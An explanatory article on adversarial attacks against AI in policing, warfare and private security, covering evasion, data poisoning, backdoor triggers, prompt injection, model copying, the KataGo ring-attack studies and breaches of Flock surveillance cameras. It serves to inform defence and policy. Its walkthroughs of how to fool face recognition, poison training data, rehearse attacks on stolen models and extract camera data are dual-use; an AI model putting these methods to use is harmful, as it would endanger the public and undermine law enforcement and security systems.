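# Adversarial exploitation of AI systems in policing, war and private defence

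## What high-responsibility AI systems are and why attacks on them are expected

Adversarial exploitation of an AI system is the deliberate use of its weaknesses by someone who gains when it fails. Computer scientists call the study of such weaknesses adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,354 references on the subject from 2021 to July 2024. Researchers have shown many of the known attacks only in research settings, where errors harm nobody. Police forces, armies and security firms use the same kinds of systems for work in which a misread photograph can lead to an arrest, a missile strike or a burglary.

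A high-responsibility AI system is one whose output can lead to force, arrest or the loss of protection, often with little time to check it. In policing, an example is a face recognition program that compares a frame from a street camera with photographs of wanted people and proposes a match. Officers may stop someone based on that match. A military example, from a Modern War Institute at West Point article by three writers from the US Army Cyber Institute, is a hypothetical system that learns to pick out enemy armoured vehicles in images. Private defence is protection for people, property or networks that is bought or run by firms and individuals rather than the state. An example is a video alarm that has to tell an intruder from a stray cat.

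Many of these systems are decision-support systems, software that gathers and analyses information and recommends actions to a human who decides. This human check may help less than hoped when time is short. The Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, recounts a 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a robot guided 26 people badly through a building. All 26 followed it in a simulated emergency moments later, and most obeyed even when it pointed to a dark room with no clear exit. The group was small and the setting artificial, but the participants had more warning than most operators get, because they had just watched the robot fail.

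An adversary is anyone who gains when the system fails and acts to make it fail. The term is morally neutral and covers a burglar, a wanted man and an enemy army, as well as a dissident who hides from an autocratic government's cameras. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, regards such evasion by dissidents as potentially protective.

### Glitches, exploits and hacking

The same wrong result can come about in different ways. A glitch is an input or situation that an intact system handles wrongly, whether or not anyone has noticed. Suppose the video alarm fails to register a person who carries a large box in front of his body. If a courier with a parcel walks past without setting it off, that is an accident, and nobody learns of the glitch. An exploit is a repeatable way of using a glitch or a software flaw to get a chosen result. A burglar who discovers the glitch and brings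 a box has an exploit, even though he has not touched the system.

Hacking means breaking into the software, hardware or network on which a system runs. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) describes a hypothetical case in which the administrator of a security robot opens an emailed brochure that contains malware. The manufacturer guarantees that the robot is hack-proof, but the malware sends the administrator's login details to criminals, and anyone who buys those details can command the robot. The attack works even if the robot's facial recognition makes no errors.

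Vassilev and colleagues draw much the same boundaries. Their taxonomy covers attacks that use the statistical nature of a learned system. They leave out ordinary inaccuracy and assign attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. Schneier defines a vulnerability as a bug that an attacker can trigger on purpose for gain, which matches the step from glitch to exploit. But he uses "hack" to mean any clever, unintended use of a system's rules, including tax avoidance, which is much broader than a break-in.

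The distinction also matters in law, because using a box to fool a camera does not involve breaking into a computer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2023), a research group at Georgetown University, nevertheless saw no need at the time to amend anti-hacking laws to address attacks on AI. It asked US agencies with authority over cybersecurity to clarify how their existing rules apply to AI weaknesses, and urged organisations that deploy AI to share information about the threat.

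### How attacks on learned systems work

Most current AI systems are built on a model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples. Comiter uses a stop sign detector to illustrate the result. The model stores pixel patterns associated with the label, such as large areas of red and the shapes of the letters, but has no concept of a sign. These patterns work well on inputs that resemble the examples, but the output may be arbitrary on inputs that differ even slightly in kind.

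In an evasion attack, the attacker changes what a system perceives so that the system misclassifies it, without touching the system itself. He looks for a change that moves the input across the boundary between two of the model's categories while a human observer still sees the original object. The change can be physical. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, printed spectacle frames caused face recognition systems to miss the wearer or mistake him for someone else. A physical change is harder to produce than an altered image file because it has to work at different distances and angles, in different lighting, and within the limits of the camera.

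Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants material in a model's training data so that it learns something he wants. In the Modern War Institute article's example, an enemy who suspects that someone is photographing his armoured vehicles paints red stars on them. The model learns to associate red stars with enemy vehicles. When war comes, he sends out vehicles without stars, and he may paint stars on civilian vehicles to draw fire to them.

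A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face recognition system that controls entry to a building and admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Without the trigger the system behaves correctly, so a test on ordinary faces is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, tampering with the training code or replacing the finished model file.

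Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the models behind chatbots. The attacker plants text in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model treats it as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text. The danger grows when the model can act as well as write. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists defences against hidden instructions and the resulting hijacking among the priorities for AI agents.

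An adversary who copies a model can practise attacks on the copy. One way to make a copy is distillation, in which the adversary sends inputs to the original, records the outputs and trains his own model on the pairs. Comiter adds two cruder methods. An attacker can steal the model file, or use the same or similar training data to build a substitute without querying the target. In the Modern War Institute scenario, the enemy sends out different types of vehicles and watches which ones draw a response. The article also raises the possibility that the enemy captures a drone with the system on board.

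An adversary's options depend heavily on his access to the model. White-box access lets him inspect the model itself, while black-box access only lets him send inputs and see outputs. There are also intermediate cases, such as knowing the model's design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. Open-weight models give everyone white-box access, since their learned parameters are published for anyone to run and inspect. Casper and colleagues report estimates that these models trail the most advanced closed ones by 3 to 12 months. White-box methods can also work against a closed system if the attack transfers, meaning that an exploit built on one model succeeds against another.

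### Early statements of the expectation

Brundage and 25 co-authors, writing after a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, predicted that attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems would become more common unless adequate defences were developed. They reasoned that the weaknesses had no solution and the systems were likely to spread. Other parts of their analysis support the forecast. AI software and research findings spread quickly, so attackers can get the same techniques as defenders. Automation reduces the effort some attacks take, which makes more targets worth attacking. Anonymity and distance from the victim may also make people more willing to attack. Their worst case was an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, causing large-scale friendly fire or strikes on civilians.

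A year later, Comiter argued more bluntly that attacks on AI are possible because of the way the algorithms learn, so they require no hacking or programming mistake, and vendors cannot patch them as they would a bug. He counted the military and law enforcement among the five areas most immediately exposed. An attacker, he wrote, may want to cause damage, hide something, or make the operator lose faith in the system. For example, if a video alarm reacts to every cat and swaying tree, its owner may switch it off, and a real intruder can then enter undetected.

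Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expected the search for such weaknesses to become "a permanent feature of military strategy". All three works are forecasts, based mainly on the properties of the technology and on laboratory results. Comiter's strongest claims, about how easily a piece of tape can make a system misread a stop sign as a green light, understate the difficulty of physical attacks.

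### The argument and what would count against it

The general argument has five premises:

1. The system's role makes its failure valuable to someone.
2. A learned system has failures that nobody can list in advance.
3. An adversary can search for those failures.
4. One exploit works on every copy of the system.
5. Repair is slow.

Each is a separate claim about the world, and any of them may be false of a particular system.

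High-responsibility systems almost by definition give someone a reason to want them to fail. If an output can lead to arrest, the person who would be arrested gains from a miss. There is also field evidence, though from a system that guards money. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check claims for unemployment benefit, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes (synthetic images of a person) or held up pictures and videos of others. It would count against the premise that adversaries value such failures if careful monitoring of a system with known faults found no attempts over a long period. So would evidence that adversaries reach the same goal more easily by other means, such as bribing a night guard instead of exploiting a flaw in a camera.

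Nobody can list all the ways these systems fail, because of how developers build and test them. Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote and a colleague can read. Developers train and test a learned model on specific cases, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that this reveals only a limited amount about how it handles the cases in between. Comiter similarly notes that the training data are finite, while an attacker can create endless variations. Even a superhuman Go program can lose to amateurs who know what kind of position it misjudges. Developers also look for failures by attacking their own systems, a practice known as red-teaming, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that this regularly fails to identify problems before deployment.

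A proof that covered every input a system could meet in service would defeat this premise, but existing proofs are partial. Randomized smoothing, for example, runs a model on many noisy versions of an input and takes the most frequent answer. It can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter that answer, where size is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual pixels. Vassilev and colleagues treat the method as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient, together with adversarial training and formal verification. However, it lowers accuracy, and its guarantee typically covers only a subset of inputs. A more basic problem is that the guarantee covers only small changes, and Hendrycks and colleagues observe that an attacker has no reason to keep his changes small. If malicious software gets past the detector, the attack has worked,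 whatever the software looks like. Similarly, a man who puts on a mask changes his image by far more than the guarantee covers.

Of the reasons to expect attacks, the strongest experimental support is for attackers' ability to search for inputs that make a model fail. An attacker with white-box access can compute which small change to the input changes the output most, then repeat the step. Without that access the attacker needs more trials, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to the model. Crowds can also search for attacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that a public competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies.

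Those results come from models that anyone can query. An enemy usually cannot see the output of a military target recogniser, and he may lose a vehicle each time he tests an attack in the field. Hendrycks and colleagues think a system may be defensible in practice if outsiders can only query it, and only a limited number of times. Researchers at RAND doubted in 2022 that attacks of this kind are practical against military systems. Trials would therefore count as evidence against the premise if capable testers, with no more access than a real adversary has, found no usable attack or spent more than a successful one would be worth.

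An exploit that works on one AI model should work on every exact copy, because the same parameters and the same input give the same output unless the designers have added randomness. Brundage and colleagues concluded that a single attack could make many robots fail at once if they run identical systems and meet the same stimulus. Whether an exploit also works on models that are only similar has to be tested. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) states that inputs made to fool one model often fool others, and treats this as a sign that the weakness lies in the data or the learning process rather than in one model's particular parameters. Feldman and colleagues argued that an army that adapts a public model retrains only a small part of it, so flaws in the rest are likely to survive, and an adversary can download the original and study it for as long as they like.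 They recommended using several different models for the same task, because relying on the single best one creates a single point of failure.

The premise that an exploit found at one site will often work at others allows for exceptions. Two installations of the same product may differ in camera, lighting, settings and software version. If tests showed that an exploit found at one site usually fails at the next, the premise would be false for that product, and attackers would have to search for a new exploit for each attack.

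A software vendor can find the faulty lines and send out a patch, but a learned model has no such lines. Hendrycks and colleagues write that models "cannot become error-free with short code patches". General defences have a poor record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods, how Athalye and colleagues circumvented seven of nine defences from a single conference in 2018, and how Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more. Adversarial training, which adds attack examples with their correct labels to the training data, holds up in tests. But it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on normal inputs and does not carry over from one type of attack to another. The position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) explains that defences keep failing because they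 address specific attacks, while an attacker needs only one route that nobody has defended.

All this concerns fixing a whole class of failures. An operator who learns of the box trick can stop that particular exploit the same evening by posting a guard or adding a motion sensor. A record of fixes that reach all sites within days and still hold when attackers know about them would count against the premise. In practice, the strongest support for it comes from exploits that operators have not noticed.

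### Why average accuracy misleads

Vendors and buyers usually describe a system by its average accuracy on a set of test inputs. A system that is 99.999 per cent accurate fails on 1 input in 100,000. If it processes 1,000 inputs a day, and nobody chooses those inputs to make it fail, it fails about once every 100 days. If most failures are harmless, as when the alarm misses a courier, the owner may reasonably be satisfied.

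If an adversary tests 300,000 independent inputs offline on a copy of the system, the probability that every result is correct is (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000, or about 0.05. He therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, and can expect to find about three. The failure rate of 1 in 100,000 then no longer describes his encounters with the system, because he can present a failing input whenever he chooses, and the system will fail on that input close to 100 per cent of the time.

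Much of the adversary's advantage comes from testing offline. At the system's normal rate of traffic, 300,000 tests would take 300 days, and an attentive operator would have a good chance of noticing them. An adversary with a copy of the system can run the tests faster and out of the operator's sight.

The example is simplified. Real tests are rarely independent, because similar inputs tend to succeed or fail together, so blind repetition finds fewer failures than the formula predicts. Judging by the figure of fewer than 1,000 queries, a directed search finds far more. The adversary must also be able to reproduce the failing input in front of the real sensor, and the deployed system must still match his copy. A lower average failure rate does not remove the problem. At 1 failure in a million, he needs about three million tests for the same 95 per cent chance of finding one, which is a matter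 of computing time if he has the copy.

### When an attack pays

A failure that an adversary can find is not yet one that he will bother to use. A simple condition, offered as an illustration and not as a measured law, shows what the decision depends on. An attack pays when

n(pV − c) > C

where n is the number of uses before repair, p the chance of success at each use, V the gain from a success, c the cost per use and C the cost of the search. The search is paid for once, while the gain comes again with every use.

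Let p = 0.5, V = 100, c = 10 and C = 200. One use brings an expected 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, far less than the search cost, so it does not pay. Ten uses bring 400, and they do. The adversary breaks even at five uses and profits from the sixth. The role of the system, the number of copies and possession of the same system each act on a different term:

| Change from the starting case | Term | Expected gain after use costs | Cost of search | Does it pay? |
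|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: one use | – | 40 | 200 | No |
| The system guards something more valuable | V rises from 100 to 500 | 240 | 200 | Yes, with one use |
| Ten copies, one use on each before repair | n rises from 1 to 10 | 400 | 200 | Yes |
| The adversary has the same system | C falls from 200 to 30 | 40 | 30 | Yes, with one use |

Having the same system also tends to raise p, because the adversary can rehearse before taking any risk. Slow repair raises n, as extra copies do. Defenders can act on the same variables by limiting queries, which raises C, and by varying models and repairing them quickly, which reduces n. Adding a second sensor of a different type lowers p, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it as a way to expose inconsistencies in a manipulated image. The risk of capture is part of c, probably the largest part for a burglar and a minor one for someone who attacks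 a network from abroad.

The condition also helps explain why attackers in the field mostly use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a New Jersey man who, according to US federal prosecutors, used wigs to help get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud. They also cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). Among 4,600 samples on which the detector was uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimal change. C is close to zero for such methods, so an adversary has little reason to attempt a sophisticated search until they stop working. The rarity of laboratory-style attacks outside the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that high-responsibility systems are safe from exploitation.

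## A superhuman Go program that amateurs can beat

Learned systems have failures that nobody can list in advance. If those failures disappear as the systems improve, a police force or an army could simply wait for a stronger model. The board game Go is a good test of whether they do, because the best Go programs far surpass any human player and anyone can download some of them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every free point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo learned from about 57 million games against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then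 looks ahead through possible moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that the network alone plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits.

The researchers expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit. A program that learns by playing against itself always trains against an opponent that is trying to win, so it should already have corrected the weaknesses that are easy to find. Search should help too, because a program that could look ahead without limit would never make a mistake.

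### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its parameters. Anyone with a working copy of a program has at least this much access. They also froze their copy of KataGo, so it did not learn from its defeats.

The attacking program began with random parameters and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player loses almost every game against a strong one, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time the attacking program's win rate passed a threshold, they made its opponent stronger, first by using later versions of KataGo and then by letting KataGo search more.

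Their first successful attack made KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacking program arranged the board so that it was ahead at that moment under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacking program lost every test game. But the rule created a new weakness, because passing is the best move in some positions.

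Training against the patched version produced a different attack, which works with or without the patch. The attacking program builds a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring. It then surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

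This attack took about 2,223 days of work on a single V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues put that at 14 per cent of the computing behind KataGo, and the follow-up by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, lowered the figure to 10 per cent. The results against KataGo without the patch were:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacking program's win rate |
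|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but it is not a practical defence. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and went back to the last position in each from which it could have won. With a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

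### Weak play that wins

The attacking program is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after a month of over 2,300 games against the public on an online Go server, it had earned only a novice's rank. A human who faces the ring attack captures the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger. So amateurs beat the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Wang and colleagues looked for this circular pattern because it separates an exploit from better play, since a program that was just a stronger player would have beaten the amateurs as well.

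Kellin Pelrine, the co-author who beat KataGo directly, was already a Go expert. Pelrine studied the attacking program's games and learned to carry out the method without computer help, then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. Pelrine even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

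The attack transferred to other programs much better when people carried it out. Without retraining, the attacking program won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). Even the best humans almost never beat either program, so these wins are more than chance, but an attacker could not rely on them. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The attacking program had learned to predict KataGo's replies specifically, whereas a person can understand the idea and adapt it to the opponent. Once someone has published the idea, other attackers can use it without repeating the search.

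### Three defences and the attacks that followed

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. They judged each one by whether a newly trained opponent could still win, since an attacker who knows about a defence will adapt to it.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun training it against the ring attack. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of its training games started from hand-written positions based on the attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacking program soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it then won 47 per cent of games, at 4,096 visits, against the May 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues found a new kind of attack on the December 2023 version, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. Wu added examples of this attack to the training,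 and its win rate fell from 91 per cent to zero. But another retrained ring attack beat the May 2024 version.

The second defence automated this contest. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo partly on games against the latest attacking program, then trained a new attacking program against the result. The final version of KataGo almost always beat the attacking programs it had trained against, but it still often lost to one trained against it afterwards.

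For the third defence, the researchers changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacking program won 2.5 per cent of its games against this new program without adaptation, and a retrained version won most of its games.

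| Defence | Search per move | Win rate of new attack | Attack's computing as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 512 visits | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 4,096 visits | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 visits | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 visits | 59% | 26% |
| The same | 65,536 visits | 42% | 26% |
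| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the researchers trained the vision transformer only briefly. Adapting the existing attack to it took less computing than training the program.

Over the nine rounds, training the defence against known attacks took only 282 processor-days, compared with 5,114 for training the attacks. This is evidence against the premise that repair is slow, at least for a single exploit that the defender understands. The weakness came back because KataGo did not generalise from the examples. The ring attacks look so alike to humans that a person who can stop one can almost certainly stop them all.

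At 4,096 visits, the best attack on the May 2024 version of KataGo won 75 per cent of games, compared with 97 per cent against the 2022 version. Between the two versions, KataGo had both become stronger and trained on ring positions as a defence, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the defence. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began to release in May 2024.

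### Whether robustness comes with scale

FAR.AI, a research non-profit whose staff worked on both Go studies, generalised from the first in its essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It guessed that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit every current learned system that does a non-trivial task. Its subjective odds were 20 per cent that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, 45 per cent that they will solve it afterwards and 35 per cent that they never will. FAR.AI also conceded that greater ability often improves robustness and that Go might be a special case.

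One reader replied that poor robustness is just inefficient learning. The reply concerned a common way of training chatbots, in which a reward model learns from human ratings and then scores the chatbot's answers. If the reward model mistakenly gives some bad answers high scores, training will push the chatbot to produce them. Human raters then mark those answers down, which corrects the reward model. Fixing each mistake takes extra rounds of rating, but a model that learns more from each example needs fewer of them. Larger models tend to learn more efficiently, so the problem should shrink with scale. On this view, the reward model only has to be right about the answers the chatbot currently gives, not about every possible input.

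The reply in defence of the essay was that the model could need an enormous number of extra examples if it has to see most exploits one by one instead of generalising from a few. The Go experiments give some support to each side. Wu's later batch of positions took effect faster than his first, as the objection would predict, although the network design had also changed in between. But after more than a year of such corrections, KataGo still had not learned something that people can easily explain to a novice.

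The objection also depends on whether the people who make the corrections see the exploits. Raters routinely see a chatbot's answers, but a burglar who finds a glitch in an alarm does not report it. Even if larger models need only a few examples to correct a flaw, the alarm's operator may not have any.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested the effect of scale on language models that sort text into categories such as spam and ordinary mail, using several model families and types of attack. Attacks succeeded steadily more often when given more computing, against both ordinary models and models with adversarial training. The study also measured how much computing an attacker needed to succeed 2 per cent of the time as the defender used more for training. For every model studied, the amount the attacker needed grew more slowly than the amount the defender used.

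Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, however, and the study concluded that defence might gain the advantage in the long run if that continued. The objection may therefore be right about the direction, but in 2024 the point at which defence overtakes attack was still an extrapolation, and sorting spam is a simple task. The many successful attacks in the more recent public competition show that commercial models were still exploitable, but a count of successes cannot show whether the larger ones were harder to attack.

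### What does not carry over to a patrol or a battlefield

Go has fixed rules. KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, and its opponent can only place a stone or pass. A camera on a patrol car receives a changing image, which makes a physical exploit less dependable. But a person in front of the camera can do far more than a Go player can, including things the designers never considered. The Go results don't show which of these effects is larger.

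The Go attacker benefits much more clearly from unlimited repetition. The ring attack took about a million training games, and each loss used only computing time. Nobody can walk past a real patrol a million times, and the risk of each attempt weighs heavily in the condition for an attack to be worthwhile. A field attacker therefore needs a copy of the system, or something close to it, to practise on.

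Anyone can download KataGo, but police forces and armies rarely publish their models. An enemy may still get a copy from captured equipment, and the Go results suggest that attackers do not always need an exact copy. Human players used the ring attack to beat FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent. Tseng and colleagues think it probably follows the same design principles as the open programs.

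KataGo also played without supervision, whereas many high-responsibility systems have a human who can overrule them. An amateur watching the game could have prevented the loss by pointing out the right move. But he would have had to check the game unprompted, because KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning usually gave no warning until it was too late. An operator who reviews only the outputs the system marks as uncertain would miss this kind of failure.

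## Police AI: face recognition, number-plate readers and written reports

People the police observe control part of the input to police AI systems, because they choose what to wear, what to attach to their cars and what to say near a microphone. In the Go experiments, the attackers also needed a copy of the program to practise on. A criminal may be able to get a copy of a police program, because much police equipment is mounted on poles beside public roads.

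Comiter expected police forces to be easier targets than armies. Most forces are small and buy finished products from private companies, and each has too little market power to demand strict security. Many also lack the protected networks and in-house specialists that an army uses to guard its data.

### How a face becomes a match

A face recognition system first locates the face in a picture and adjusts it to a standard size and position. A neural network then converts it into a vector, here a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction, while photographs of different people produce vectors that point in different directions. The police store one vector for each photograph on their list. When a new face arrives, the system typically measures the angle θ between its vector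 u and each stored vector v, and proposes a match if

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that someone has to choose. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose τ is 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. A street photograph of a wanted man gives a vector 30 degrees from his stored one. The cosine is 0.87, so the system proposes a match. If he wears something that moves the vector to 70 degrees from the stored one, the cosine falls to 0.34 and the system does not propose a match.

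Getting matched to a chosen person is usually harder than hiding. The man can hide by moving his vector far enough from his own stored one in any direction, but to pass for a particular woman he has to bring it within 53 degrees of hers. With several hundred dimensions, most directions don't bring his vector close to that of anyone on the list.

The two attacks also harm different people. An attacker who hides from the system leaves the police without a match. If the system mistakes him for someone else, officers have a false suspect, who may have to prove where she was, and he gains time while they look for her. If he only wants a distraction, he can imitate anyone on the list, so a longer list gives him more faces he could match.

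An early physical experiment achieved both results with the printed spectacle frames that Vassilev and colleagues describe. The attacker computes a colour pattern for the frames that shifts the vector in the direction he wants. Comiter compares such glasses with the old trick of cutting or dyeing one's hair. A pattern computed for one network may not work on another, so he overstates their effect when he calls them "universally successful" at degrading the best systems. The experiment is also older than his 2019 essay, so it does not show how often such glasses would fool the networks that police buy now. The wearer cannot see the similarity score in the control room, so he learns that the glasses have failed when officers stop him.

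### Misread plates

A number-plate reader photographs a passing vehicle, finds the plate, reads the characters and checks them against a list of wanted vehicles. It also records the date, time and place of each scan. Repeated scans can create a record of where a vehicle travels (Land Line, *Your truck is on camera. Who gets to track it?*, 2026).

If a number-plate system looks for an exact match, one misread character makes it check the wrong plate. Suppose a reader gets each character right 99.5 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. It reads a seven-character plate correctly with a probability of 0.995^7, or about 0.966, so it misreads about 1 plate in 29. Most misreadings match nothing on the list. Any misreading helps a wanted driver, but it endangers an innocent driver only if the wrong characters match a wanted car's plate.

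Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera* reports that, in the records of one roadside camera, the plate detector had mistaken a motorcyclist's American flag patch for a number plate. The error was accidental, but someone could exploit the same weakness, for instance by showing the camera plate-like patterns to fill its records with false entries.

A criminal can use simpler methods, such as covering his plate or copying the plate of a similar car. Better character recognition does not help against a copied plate, because the reader already identifies the characters correctly and the police then look for the owner of the other car.

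### Breaking into cameras and accounts

An intruder can exploit a plate reader by breaking into it, without making the model misread anything. The best-documented case concerns Flock Safety, a US company with more than 120,000 cameras across the country, according to KCUR's *Missouri governor orders guardrails on Flock cameras and automated license plate readers* (2026).

In November 2025 the security researcher Jon Gaines published a white paper on flaws in Flock's equipment. Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?* reports that Gaines bought a second-hand camera and, with physical access to it, needed less than 30 seconds to get into its internal data and be able to install any software on it. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59403 Detail*, a US government record of one flaw, describes camera software that exposed administrative functions, including a restart, without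 checking who was using them.

Flock Safety (2025) replied the next day that the white paper compiled findings Gaines had already published and reported to the company. It said that an attacker would need physical access to a device and "intimate knowledge" of its hardware, and that the flaws did not affect customers' ability to do their work. It added that customers did not need to take any action, because Flock owns and maintains the cameras.

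The need for physical access does little to protect a device that hangs over a public road or can be bought second-hand, though it limits the damage because an attacker has to reach each camera separately. Another failure required no physical access. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* found that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, which can zoom in on people and follow them, were accessible online without a password. Anyone who found one could watch live video, download 30 days of footage and change the settings. A burglar could have used the live video to see when a street was empty. The technologist Benn Jordan had discovered the exposure and shared it with Gaines. The reporter confirmed it by standing under a camera in Bakersfield, California, and watching himself on his phone.

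A stolen login may be more useful to an attacker than a stolen camera, because one account can search across many cameras. Jalopnik reports that 3 per cent of Flock's police customers had declined multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Without it, a stolen password is enough to log in. According to a 404 Media report reposted on Poliverso, infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords, had captured login details of government users, and a researcher had found Flock accounts for sale on a Russian cybercrime forum. Offering an account for sale does not prove that the login works, and Flock maintains that its system has never suffered a real breach.

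Someone with a valid login can abuse number-plate data without an exploit or a break-in, and multi-factor authentication does not stop them. KCUR reports that the police of St. Charles County, Missouri, banned Flock cameras after a former civilian employee abused the data.

### What a stolen camera contains

In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* that hackers had torn down a Flock camera above a roadway and made a near-complete copy of its data. Flock had said that encryption on the device protected its cameras. According to Constantin (2026), in *Why just destroy them*, the hackers, who call themselves stegan0gram, found a key in an unencrypted part of the storage and used it to unlock another part that contained much of the camera's video and still images. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted.

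The camera had photographed about 50,200 vehicles in 21 days, or nearly 2,400 a day. Digital Trends reports almost 1.6 million images in total, which works out at about 32 per vehicle. The software also detected people, and recorded each person's position in the frame and the confidence level of the detection.

The detection models may be the most useful part of the copy for an adversary. WIRED journalists ran the recovered models on their own test footage, and the models picked out a person in a selfie. Anyone else with the files can do the same, and can test stickers, clothing or altered plates against the models before approaching a real camera, though running a model is only the first step towards fooling it. The hackers said they wanted to expose surveillance, but they also said they were publishing their method so that others could copy it, which would make the next theft easier.

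A Flock spokesperson said that removing the camera was illegal and that the company had received no vulnerability report through its official channels.

### Repairs and new rules

In *Flock Security Testing 2026*, Castaldo (2026), Flock's chief information security officer, writes that the company hired the security firm Bishop Fox to attack its products between January and March 2026 and gave the testers its source code. They found 36 issues. According to Castaldo, Flock had fixed 24 of them by 22 September, including both critical and all seven high-severity issues, and the testers had confirmed the fixes. The public summary breaks down only 28 of the 36 issues by severity, though customers can download the full report.

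One fix is Secure Boot on older plate readers. When the camera starts, each stage of the software checks the digital signature of the next before running it, so altered software does not run. Castaldo presents this as the answer to the theft of images from stolen older cameras. A signature check alone does not hide a key in unencrypted storage, so how much it helps against stegan0gram's method depends on how the group got in. Flock decided to keep the old Android 8.1 operating system on its first generation of cameras and write the security updates itself.

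There is evidence for both sides of the argument about slow repair. Flock can send most fixes to its cameras centrally, which is faster than waiting for hundreds of police forces to act. But it did not make multi-factor authentication compulsory until August 2026, nine months after the white paper, although this measure requires no advance in AI.

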